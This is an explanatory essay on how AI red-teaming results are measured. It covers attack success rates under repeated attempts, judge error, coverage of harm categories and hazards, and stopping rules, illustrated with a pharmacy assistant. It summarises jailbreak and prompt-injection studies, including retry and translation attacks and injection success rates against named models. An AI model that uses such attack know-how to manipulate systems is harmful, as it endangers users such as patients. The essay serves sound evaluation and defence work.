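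Khlaaf also criticizes AI researchers for borrowing security scoring schemes such as DREAD, which rates a vulnerability on factors such as how much damage it could do. Khlaaf considers such scores subjective and points out that they rank individual vulnerabilities instead of examining the design. The complaint about subjectivity also applies to hazard analysis, since Khlaaf and OpenAI's analysts relied on expert judgement to rate the hazards of Codex. The complaint about design is stronger, because these schemes can only score flaws that someone has already found.

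Microsoft's scheme answers part of this objection. The warfarin case would fit into its five parts, with the patient as the actor, a request for "my usual tablets" as the technique, the nightly copy as the weakness and a serious bleed as the impact. Starting from the impact is also close to starting from a loss. But the scheme only lets testers record the nightly copy once they know about it, and has no step that would lead them to it. The STPA analysts found it by asking what information each controller receives.

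Khlaaf wants to keep threat models. An attacker can manipulate a model into causing harm, so a threat can count as a kind of hazard, and threat modelling can be part of a wider safety analysis. The pharmacy's analysts could therefore write threat models for the hazards on their list that somebody might cause on purpose. H5 clearly needs one, but H2, in which a patient runs out of a drug, mostly happens without an attacker.

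### An attack success rate as a measurement

Once a red team has a threat model, it can try to measure how well a system withstands the threat, often with an attack success rate. Readers use these rates to rank models or check whether a fix worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, examines when such comparisons make sense.

The researchers treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, in the way that a survey estimates the views of a population. The probability has no definite value until the testers specify three things, which the researchers call a probabilistic threat model:

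- the criterion that makes a response a success for the attacker
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, resources and methods

The testers also need a rule for combining several attempts into one result. Finally, they need a judge, a person or program that labels each response, and they must know how often the judge is wrong.

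Two rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each test measures its probability accurately. The researchers illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If 65 per cent of patients survive two years on a new treatment and 40 per cent survive three years on the old one, comparing the two figures is worthless however many patients took part.

They found a mistake of this kind in a well-known 2023 jailbreak study. The study tested a new attack that put each harmful request to a model eight times under each of 49 settings. A program then picked the most promising of the 392 responses. This attack succeeded on 89 per cent of requests. A rival attack, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31 per cent but got only one response per request. The new attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures.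 A fairer test would have given the rival 392 tries as well, using the different strings it produces as it runs.

### What retries do to a rate

In most jailbreak studies, the "attack success rate" is the share of goals that the attacker achieves, although the term suggests the share of attacks that work. A goal often counts as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds, so more attempts produce a higher rate even though the attack is no better.

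Take an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, and 100 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63 per cent.

The former partner, who can send 100 messages a day, is more likely than not to succeed within a day with a jailbreak that fails 99 times out of 100. If the chain lowered the daily limit to 10 messages, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. An attacker who tried on three evenings under the 100-message limit would have a 95 per cent chance of success.

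Repeating a plain request can work as well as an elaborate jailbreak. The Microsoft researchers took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and put each one to the same model, Llama 2, 50 times without any jailbreak, using a setting that makes the model's choice of words unusually random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88 per cent with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

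*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works, whereas the usual rule requires just one success. Under the stricter rule, the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises. An attack that works 90 per cent of the time would score 35 per cent over ten attempts, compared with almost 100 per cent under the usual rule. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, while the usual rule suits an attacker who needs only one success.

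The calculation above also assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose an attacker has 100 goals and the attack succeeds, on average, on 1 per cent of first attempts. If each goal has a 1 per cent chance per attempt, the attacker will achieve about 63 of them within 100 attempts each. If the attack always works for one goal and never for the other 99, the attacker will achieve only one.

Real results lie between these extremes. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7 per cent of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the goals had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the rate would have risen to 38 per cent after 10 attempts and 99 per cent after 100. It actually rose to 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because some goals were much harder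 than others. (The match with the 63 per cent above is a coincidence.) Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and Anthropic described its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust to date on an outside test of prompt injection.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of difficulty to predict what a persistent attacker would achieve. They try each goal a modest number of times, *n*, and estimate from the results how the chances of success vary between goals. They summarise the hard end of that spread in a number α. The share of goals still unachieved after a larger number of attempts, *N*, is then roughly

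(share unachieved after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

If 40 per cent of goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts and the exponent α is 0.5, 400 attempts would leave 40 × (1/4)^0.5, or 20 per cent. A low α means that many goals are very hard, so success rises slowly with extra attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found an attack that did worse than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold for an attacker who makes many. Their method assumes that attempts are independent, so a person who learns from each refusal could do better than it predicts.

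### Goals, targets and judges

A success rate also depends on the requests testers choose. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks included requests that supposedly broke AI companies' rules, and models answered many of them without any jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the rules forbids. The Microsoft researchers checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of these only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden. The high success rates in this category therefore don't show that the models were unsafe.

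Failure rates also depend on the kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated red-teamer, and on 3.77 per cent of attacks with instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. The probability of a real break-in also depends on how often people attack and what the model can access.

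The success of an attack also depends on the system around the model. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, one prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a computer.

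Judges introduce errors of their own. If attacks truly succeed with probability *a*, and the judge recognises a share *T* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *F* of failures, the expected rate is

*T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*).

In an example from the Microsoft researchers, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80 per cent of responses correctly on both. Out of 100 responses from the first system, the judge correctly flags 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 failures, for a measured success rate of 46 per cent. On the second, it correctly flags 45 successes and wrongly flags 15 failures, for a measured rate of 60 per cent. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on every system and every kind of attack.

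Of the 18 red-teaming tools in CSET's survey that could run tests directly, more than half offered an AI model to score the results, and the survey found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96 per cent. A language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing counted four, or 2.7 per cent, which moved the attack from first place to last. When the researchers read one model's responses, they found that 31 out of 50 just translated the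 request back into English.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent each plain request to Llama 2 a hundred times. The phrase-matching judge found at least one success for every request, and the language-model judge found one for half of them. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain because the team did not repeat the whole experiment or check the judges against independent human labels, but a gap of 93 percentage points between judges is too large to ignore.

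The Microsoft researchers' argument applies when someone uses success rates to call one system safer than another. They acknowledge that it doesn't count against red-teamers who only want examples of failure. Some researchers have already changed their practice. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, gives competing attacks of the same type equal access and an equal number of queries. Companies' own reports are harder to compare. VentureBeat found that by mid-2026, Anthropic had reported how the success of prompt injection rose over 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI had given a single score from a different test, Meta had used a third test, and Google had published no results for such attacks.

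The pharmacy could report a rate that others can interpret. Suppose its testers play the former partner in 200 trials of up to 100 messages each, and in 6 trials they obtain the name of a medicine that a pharmacist confirms is in the patient's record. The success rate is 3 per cent per evening. The testers sent nearly 20,000 messages, so the same 6 successes give a rate of 0.03 per cent per message. Both figures are correct, but the rate per evening is more useful to the patient because it estimates how likely the former partner is to succeed in an evening of trying.

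## Coverage

Coverage is the fraction of a defined set of conditions, behaviours or hazards that testing has exercised. It differs from a success rate, which measures how often an attack works in the cases that testers tried. Testers can usually count what they exercised from their records. The dispute is about which set to measure against, because the same tests can cover all of one set and almost none of another.

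### What programmers count

Programmers can take the denominator for a coverage figure from the code. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that ran at least once during testing, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occurred at least once. Suppose part of the pharmacy's ordering system receives an order, flags it for a pharmacist if the patient is pregnant, and then files it. One test with a pregnant patient runs every instruction, so statement coverage is 100 per cent, but branch coverage is 50 per cent because no test has followed the path for a patient who isn't pregnant.

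Even full code coverage doesn't show that a program is correct, because it measures only how much of the existing code has been run. The Mars Polar Lander's programmers could have run every line of their software without learning that a requirement was missing. But a low figure is useful, because testers can trace it to specific lines that nobody has run.

Code coverage doesn't help testers judge how thoroughly they have tested a language model. The model's code is a fairly short program that combines the prompt with billions of numbers set during training, and those numbers make the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. The program goes through nearly the same steps whatever the prompt is, so a single question about antacids would exercise almost all of it.

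Some researchers have therefore looked for a denominator inside the network. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about pictures, cites evidence that tests can raise neuron coverage without getting better at finding defects. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) compares several internal measures, reasoning that a good one should rise noticeably when testers add jailbreaks to a set of ordinary questions. *RACC* (2026) measures only activity related to safety, and counts the pairs of safety concepts that tests activate together. This is closer to what a red team cares about, but several of its measures rely on typical scenarios that the researchers extracted from a sample of prompts, so the denominator leaves out any scenario that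 wasn't in the sample.

### Lists of harms

Red teams more often use a list of harm categories. The list is easy to explain to a manager and makes it obvious when nobody has tested a category, such as leaks of personal data. But a category can be marked as covered after a single test, so the pharmacy's testers could cover "medical advice" with one question about cough syrup.

More red-teaming effort doesn't lengthen the list of harmful behaviours being tested. In a public challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. All the attempts targeted 44 behaviours that the organisers had chosen, an average of about 41,000 attempts per behaviour.

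The figure also depends on how finely testers divide the list. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an automated system that attacks AI agents, using 9 categories of risk and 12 attack strategies. Within its first 500 successful attacks, it had reached every category and every strategy. It had reached more than 95 of the 108 combinations of category and strategy with attacks that start from the agent's internal state, but only a little over 65 with attacks from outside. For the outside attacks, coverage was therefore 100 per cent by category and about 60 per cent by combination.

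Researchers who build such systems often count a category as covered only if an attack in it succeeded. If the pharmacy's testers try all eight kinds of question that patients ask, and the assistant fails on two, they would report 25 per cent coverage despite having tested every kind. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), which uses such a measure, acknowledges that a high score can mean either a better red team or a less safe model. A perfectly safe model would score zero however thoroughly anyone tested it. The measure is reasonable for comparing two attackers on the same model, but a buyer can't use it to learn how much of the model's behaviour anyone has checked.

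General lists also don't account for the norms of the place where people will use the system, a criticism that *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* repeats.

### Combinations of conditions

Many failures need two or more conditions at once. The assistant might handle misspelled names well and epilepsy drugs well, but fail when a patient misspells an epilepsy drug. Testers can look for such failures by describing a conversation with a few attributes and combining their values. The pharmacy's testers choose six:

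| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Who is typing | Patient, relative, paid carer, stranger | 4 |
| Patient's age | Under 65, 65 to 79, 80 or over | 3 |
| Question | Dose, missed dose, side effect, interaction, storage, repeat order, delivery, urgent symptom | 8 |
| Drug group | Blood thinners, epilepsy drugs, opioids and seven others | 10 |
| Name of the drug | Correct, misspelled, foreign brand | 3 |
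| Conversation so far | None, short, long, resumed after a break | 4 |

There are 4 × 3 × 8 × 10 × 3 × 4 = 11,520 combinations. At five minutes each, one tester would need 960 hours.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical for larger products. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested an in-car assistant at BMW that recommends places such as restaurants. It described requests with 13 features, which gave 11,664,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, the speed the paper assumes in another example, one computer would need almost two years to test them all.

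Software testers usually build a covering array instead of testing every combination of all the attributes. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a covering array as a minimal set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two attributes, or any three or more if the testers have the resources. The pharmacy's table has 405 pairs of values, which we count by multiplying the sizes of every two attributes (4 × 3, 4 × 8, and so on) and adding the 15 products. Each conversation covers 15 of these pairs. Testers need at least 80 conversations, because they have to pair each of the 8 questions with each of the 10 drug groups. Eighty are also enough to cover all the other pairs, and one tester could finish them in a day.

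The testers could then truthfully report any of these figures for the same 80 conversations:

| Denominator | Number in the set | Covered by the 80 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values | 405 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 2,602 | At most 61% |
| Complete combinations | 11,520 | 0.7% |

Even the 100 per cent depends on how the testers drew up the table. If they had treated question and drug group as one attribute with 80 values, they would have needed at least 320 tests to cover every pair. Those tests would also have covered every combination of a question, a drug group and any third attribute. Two teams that both report full pairwise coverage may therefore have done very different amounts of testing. *M³-Test* likewise notes, for tests with altered pictures and text, that what full coverage guarantees depends on how testers divide the conditions.

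A test can also miss a failure in a pair it covers. Each of the 80 tests uses one of thousands of possible wordings and runs it once. If the assistant gives a wrong answer about missed epilepsy tablets once in 50 conversations, the one test that covers this pair has a 98 per cent chance of missing the error.

A bigger gap is that none of the six attributes describes the state of the patient's record. In all 80 conversations the record would match the nightly copy, so the assistant could pass every test and still reorder cancelled warfarin. Adding a seventh attribute, whether a doctor has changed the record since the last copy, would raise the number of pairs by 64 to 469, because each of its two values pairs with the 32 existing ones. The old tests cover 437 of these pairs, or 93 per cent, but they miss all 32 pairs with a changed record, including the one in which a patient asks for a repeat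 order.

With the new attribute, the testers could still cover every pair in 80 conversations, so including it takes almost no extra effort. But they couldn't tell from the original table that it was missing.

### Automated search and diversity

Developers can also automate the search for failures and measure how broad the search was. Sorokin and colleagues built an evolutionary program that scores each test by how close it came to making the system fail, then combines features of the best tests to produce new ones. They compared it with random tests and with a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any four features. In one case study, they tested six language models with unsafe requests.

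The search produced failures about twice as often as the best alternative, but not more kinds of failure. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods, grouped similar ones, and counted how many groups each method reached. Random tests reached more groups than the search on four of the six models. On DeepSeek-V3, for instance, they reached 89 per cent of the groups and the search reached 79 per cent. The search did slightly better on GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to break, with 98 per cent against 96. The covering array did no better than random testing on any of the six models. This is disappointing for combinatorial testing, although the result comes from one set of features and two-hour runs. These percentages cover only failures that at least one method found, so a method can score 100 per cent even if every method missed a serious failure.

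A common method of automated red-teaming is to train one model to attack another by rewarding it for each success. The attacking model then tends to repeat whatever worked. *Active Attacks* (2025) shows examples in which several earlier attacking models had settled on prompts from a single category of hazard. Its own method, designed to push the attacking model toward harder targets, found successful prompts in 6 of 11 categories.

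*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured the effect over three training runs, each targeting the same 25 harmful behaviours. The researchers converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to calculate how far apart any two attacks were. By the end of training, the trained attacker's prompts were closer together than the untrained model's on 22 of the behaviours in one run and on 24 in each of the others. The spread had shrunk by more than a quarter on 16 to 20 behaviours.

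A companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found one way this happens. One four-word opening came to dominate the attacks. For several rounds, the training rewarded prompts that used it and slightly penalised those that didn't, and later it continued to penalise the alternatives. Even attacks on different behaviours became more alike, as the average distance between them fell from 0.232 to between 0.124 and 0.178.

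Some developers use a grid to keep automated searches from converging on similar attacks. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), each cell combines a category of risk with a style of attack, such as role play or slang, and the program looks for effective attacks in many cells. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) also keeps an archive of attacks spread over several dimensions, and gives as a reason that human testers converge on similar patterns too. A grid lets testers measure how much of it they have covered, but people choose the rows and columns, so like any other list it leaves out whatever they didn't think to include.

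How diverse a set of attacks looks depends on the measure:

- **Wording.** *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses a score, common in earlier work, that rises as prompts share fewer words and phrases. Testers could raise it by paraphrasing one attack many times.
- **Meaning.** *OpenRT* (2026) uses the average distance between the meanings of successful prompts. A hundred questions about the doses of a hundred drugs might score well, although they all look for the same kind of error.
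- **Topics.** *Jailbreak-Zero* counts the distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts.
- **Techniques.** *AutoPI* (2026), which studies prompt injection, counts the share of listed techniques that produced at least one success. Its attacker works from the same list, so it could score well just because the list suits it. The researchers therefore added a measure of diversity that doesn't use the list, and compared attackers at equal numbers of successes, since more successes tend to include more techniques.

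Only the last of these is a fraction of a defined set. The others measure how spread out the attacks are, but not how much they miss. Testers need separate statistical methods to estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen.

### Hazards as the denominator

The pharmacy's analysts can also measure coverage against their STPA table, which lists eight unsafe control actions, four for placing an order and four for handing a conversation to a pharmacist. Testers who type prompts into the assistant, using made-up records that never change, could test about three of them. They could check whether the assistant ignores a request for an epilepsy drug, answers by itself when a patient reports a swollen face, or gives its own advice on a double dose before handing over. They could not test the order for a cancelled drug or the handover to a closed branch. Coverage of three out of eight is much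 less reassuring than 100 per cent of pairs, but it is more informative because each missing item is a way a patient could get hurt.

This denominator comes from the ways the system can harm people rather than from the prompts testers think of. It is specific to the product, and testers can base their test plans on it. But if an analyst overlooks a hazard, that hazard is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

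The analysts' hazard list is also very coarse for failures inside the model. "A patient has wrong information about how to take a medicine" is one entry, so a single test would count as covering it. The analysts would have to break that hazard down further, and the table of drug groups, questions and spellings is a sensible way to do so. Using the list and the table together therefore works better than using either alone.

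### Where testers go by themselves

The choice of denominator would matter less if testers who chose their own attacks spread them across everything that could go wrong. The best-known early evidence on this comes from Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. They asked the crowdworkers to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics, but deliberately left the rest open to encourage creativity.

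About 50 people wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working quickly. Some reused a template requesting an insulting term that began with a given letter for a group of people, and changed only the letter and the group. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common subjects in a sample of 1,000 attacks that reviewers labelled.

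According to Feffer and colleagues, workers with little time stuck to attacks that easily produced harmful outputs. Anthropic's data only partly fit this explanation. Attempts to elicit offensive language were very common, even though they seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on violence. How easy an attack was to write may have mattered as much as its chance of success.

The dataset has clear gaps, but their cause is less clear. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models could write code. The dataset also had no attacks that asked the assistant to play a nasty character, which their own staff had discovered would make it misbehave. Reviewers often used the label "Other", which suggested to the researchers that no fixed list of labels was likely to be complete. These models are very old, but the lesson about people paid by the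 task probably still holds.

### Exercises designed for coverage

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* presents three public exercises from late 2024 as a way to improve coverage. The organisers, led by the non-profit Humane Intelligence, thought that companies' own teams were too alike and too attached to their employers' lists of harms. One exercise, run with NIST, enrolled 457 members of the public to test AI assistants for meals, travel and films. For another, the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers and asked them to judge the list of risks as well as the models.

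The third has the fullest published results, in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, brought together 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. They held workshops to decide which biases mattered in each country, and settled on four categories plus a fifth, "unique challenges", for biases particular to one country. Teams earned bonus points for breadth, depth within a category, and attacks that didn't repeat a strategy.

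The 1,335 successful attacks were spread fairly evenly across the categories. Of these, 26 per cent concerned gender, 23 per cent race, religion or ethnicity, 23 per cent geography or nationality, and 19 per cent social class. Just under 10 per cent fell in the open category. This category may have deserved more attention, because annotators accepted 77 per cent of its regional-language submissions, the highest rate of the five categories. Testers had little reason to attempt it, since a team could earn the breadth bonus with successes in any four categories.

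The exercise had no comparison group without bonuses, so we can't tell how much of the even coverage came from the scoring. That coverage was also within a single kind of harm. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), which brought in more than 80 people from 14 countries, was about leaked data.

### Guided and unguided testers

The most direct comparison of guided and unguided human testers is Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation, choosing at random which rule to try to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, which group of people to target. The researchers then mixed samples of these conversations with attacks from Anthropic and DEF CON and with real conversations in which users had flagged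 a model's behaviour as undesirable, and sorted the combined set into 20 clusters by meaning.

The guided testers mostly covered the topics in their instructions, and their most common themes were gender and racial bias. Their conversations were no more spread out than those of the other groups, with 56 per cent falling in their three largest clusters, compared with 52 per cent for Anthropic's testers and 43 per cent for DEF CON's. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than detailed ones, and that detailed instructions let organisers control where testers look. The second conclusion has better support. This was not a controlled experiment, because the three groups attacked different models under different conditions.

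The comparison with real users is more worrying for all three red teams. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of the flagged real conversations, but no more than 1.3 per cent of any red team's. Questions about software and images made up another 13 per cent of the flagged real conversations and almost none of the attacks. Some of these gaps have simple causes; for example, the guided testers could not upload files. Still, a patient asking the pharmacy's assistant for advice looks much more like the flagged users than like any of the red teams.

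*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied only the instructions, with AI models as the testers. The researchers first reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found 13 ways in which instructions differ. They then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

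Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4 per cent when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1 per cent for instructions that defined harm explicitly and 18.7 per cent for those that didn't. More specific instructions sometimes did worse. On the largest target model, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", but about 5 per cent when they specified loss of life, whether or not they mentioned the poison ricin. The researchers think the specific requests triggered the model's refusals.

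Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, at 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude from this that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their results support a more modest claim, because they measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm the testers found, and their statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation. Examples and definitions also came from particular templates, so something else about those templates may have caused the differences. But it is sound advice that anyone who reports red-teaming results should publish or at least describe the instructions. If the pharmacy chain had asked its ten specialists to look for bad medical advice, the absence of privacy problems from their report would reflect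 what they were asked to find more than how the assistant handled privacy.

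## Stopping rules, and what finding nothing shows

Once a team has decided what to test, it must decide how much testing is enough. A stopping rule is a criterion, set before testing starts, for deciding when to stop. Most of the exercises described so far ended when the time or money ran out. Participants at DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes each, SecureBio had eighteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the pharmacy's ten specialists had two weeks.

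Automated red teams often stop when they reach a fixed budget. The system in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, attacks until it has used a set number of queries. Fixing the budget beforehand has some value because it prevents testers from stopping early when the results look good. But the budget measures only how much testing was done, so if the testers find nothing, someone still has to work out what that means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red-teaming can miss important classes of risk.

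### What a clean run supports

Suppose the chain draws 1,000 of its patients' real conversations at random, and the assistant gets every one right. Its failure rate might be zero, but an assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations would also get all 1,000 right nine times out of ten.

If the assistant fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, testers rule out any *p* that would make their clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate they can't rule out:

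*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

For 1,000 clean conversations this is 0.3 per cent, or up to 3,000 failures in a million conversations. The table shows how many failures would still be possible after longer clean runs if the assistant had 50,000 conversations a day.

| Clean conversations | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 1,500 a day |
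| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 5 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every two days |

Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were above it, a run this long with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

Many managers would rather know how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated this for an observer with no prior opinion about the software. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Software that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has even odds of lasting another 1,000. The result is almost identical for conversations, so after 1,000 clean tests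 the pharmacy would have about even odds of getting through its next 1,000 conversations, or about half an hour at 50,000 a day, without a failure.

### Conditions for using the bound

The bound applies only when tests resemble real use in how often each kind of input occurs, which engineers call the operational profile. Red-teamers deliberately depart from this profile. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red team that uses each result to choose its next test, and it found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did. The paper adds that its results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment". A search that finds nothing doesn't estimate them either, because no formula connects the prompts it tried with the questions patients ask.

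A red team can use the bound if it samples from a threat model instead of ordinary use. After the chain has fixed the leak of patients' records, its testers might play the former partner for another 200 evenings and fail every time. They could then rule out a success rate above 1.5 per cent per evening, but only for attackers with the same access, skill and methods.

The tests must also be independent. If testers produced the 1,000 conversations by asking 100 questions ten times each, and the assistant either always or never fails on a given question, the testers have only 100 independent results. The bound is then 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

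The bound also holds only if the judge notices every failure. If a judge recognises only half the wrong answers, the bound for 1,000 clean tests doubles to 0.6 per cent. A judge who compares each order with the pharmacy's nightly copy would never notice an order for cancelled warfarin, so even a million clean tests would put no limit on the rate of that failure.

The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* requires perfect detection for such evidence, along with unchanged software and an unchanged pattern of use. According to the chapter, evaluators cannot relax these conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence. A small change in a program's inputs can greatly change its behaviour, so nobody knows how much confidence to subtract.

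Fixing a failure also changes the software, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again from zero. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence of reliability than 10,000 hours with ten failures that engineers then fixed, although neither program has a known defect at the end.

Even restarting the count can mislead if the team restarts often enough. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.3 per cent of conversations, and the chain's fixes make no difference. Each attempt at 1,000 clean conversations then has a 5 per cent chance of success, but a team that makes ten attempts has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the chain reports only the final run, readers will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

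The overall failure rate can also be low while the rate for one serious hazard is high. If one conversation in 2,000 is about urgent symptoms, 30,000 random conversations will include about 15 of them. Finding no failures would rule out an overall failure rate above 1 in 10,000, but for urgent symptoms only a rate above 18 per cent. The chain therefore needs a separate test for each serious hazard, with enough conversations in which that hazard could occur.

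### Safety integrity levels

In industrial engineering, the international standard IEC 61508 grades protective functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function needed only occasionally, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. The ranges below come from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation by the 61508 Association. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the standard's guidance on how many times a function would have to be called on without failing to support each level.

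| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The third column applies the 3/*n* rule to the strict end of each range. A run of 1,000 demands without a failure gives a bound of 0.3 per cent, which is within the range for SIL 2, but under the guidance it would qualify only for SIL 1.

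Khlaaf and Myers West use these levels as an example of the kind of threshold they think AI developers lack. In the pharmacy, engineers can support claims about ordinary software differently from claims about a model. The ordering system checks the live record to protect patients from orders for cancelled drugs. The analysts calculated from the design that the one-minute gap lets through at most one such order in 720, which is within the range for SIL 2. The chain would still need evidence that programmers had built the check correctly. It has no similar calculation for the model's ability to recognise urgent symptoms, so to support SIL 2 by testing, it would need 3,000 urgent conversations with no missed handovers.

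These numbers alone aren't enough to claim a SIL. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop software, because it treats software failures as systematic. Its guidance on failure-free demands is advisory and applies to existing software.

### The limits of reliability testing

Aircraft need much lower failure rates than the pharmacy does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and they could infer little about the rate from one failure.

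Engineers can't get around this by fixing bugs until few remain. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

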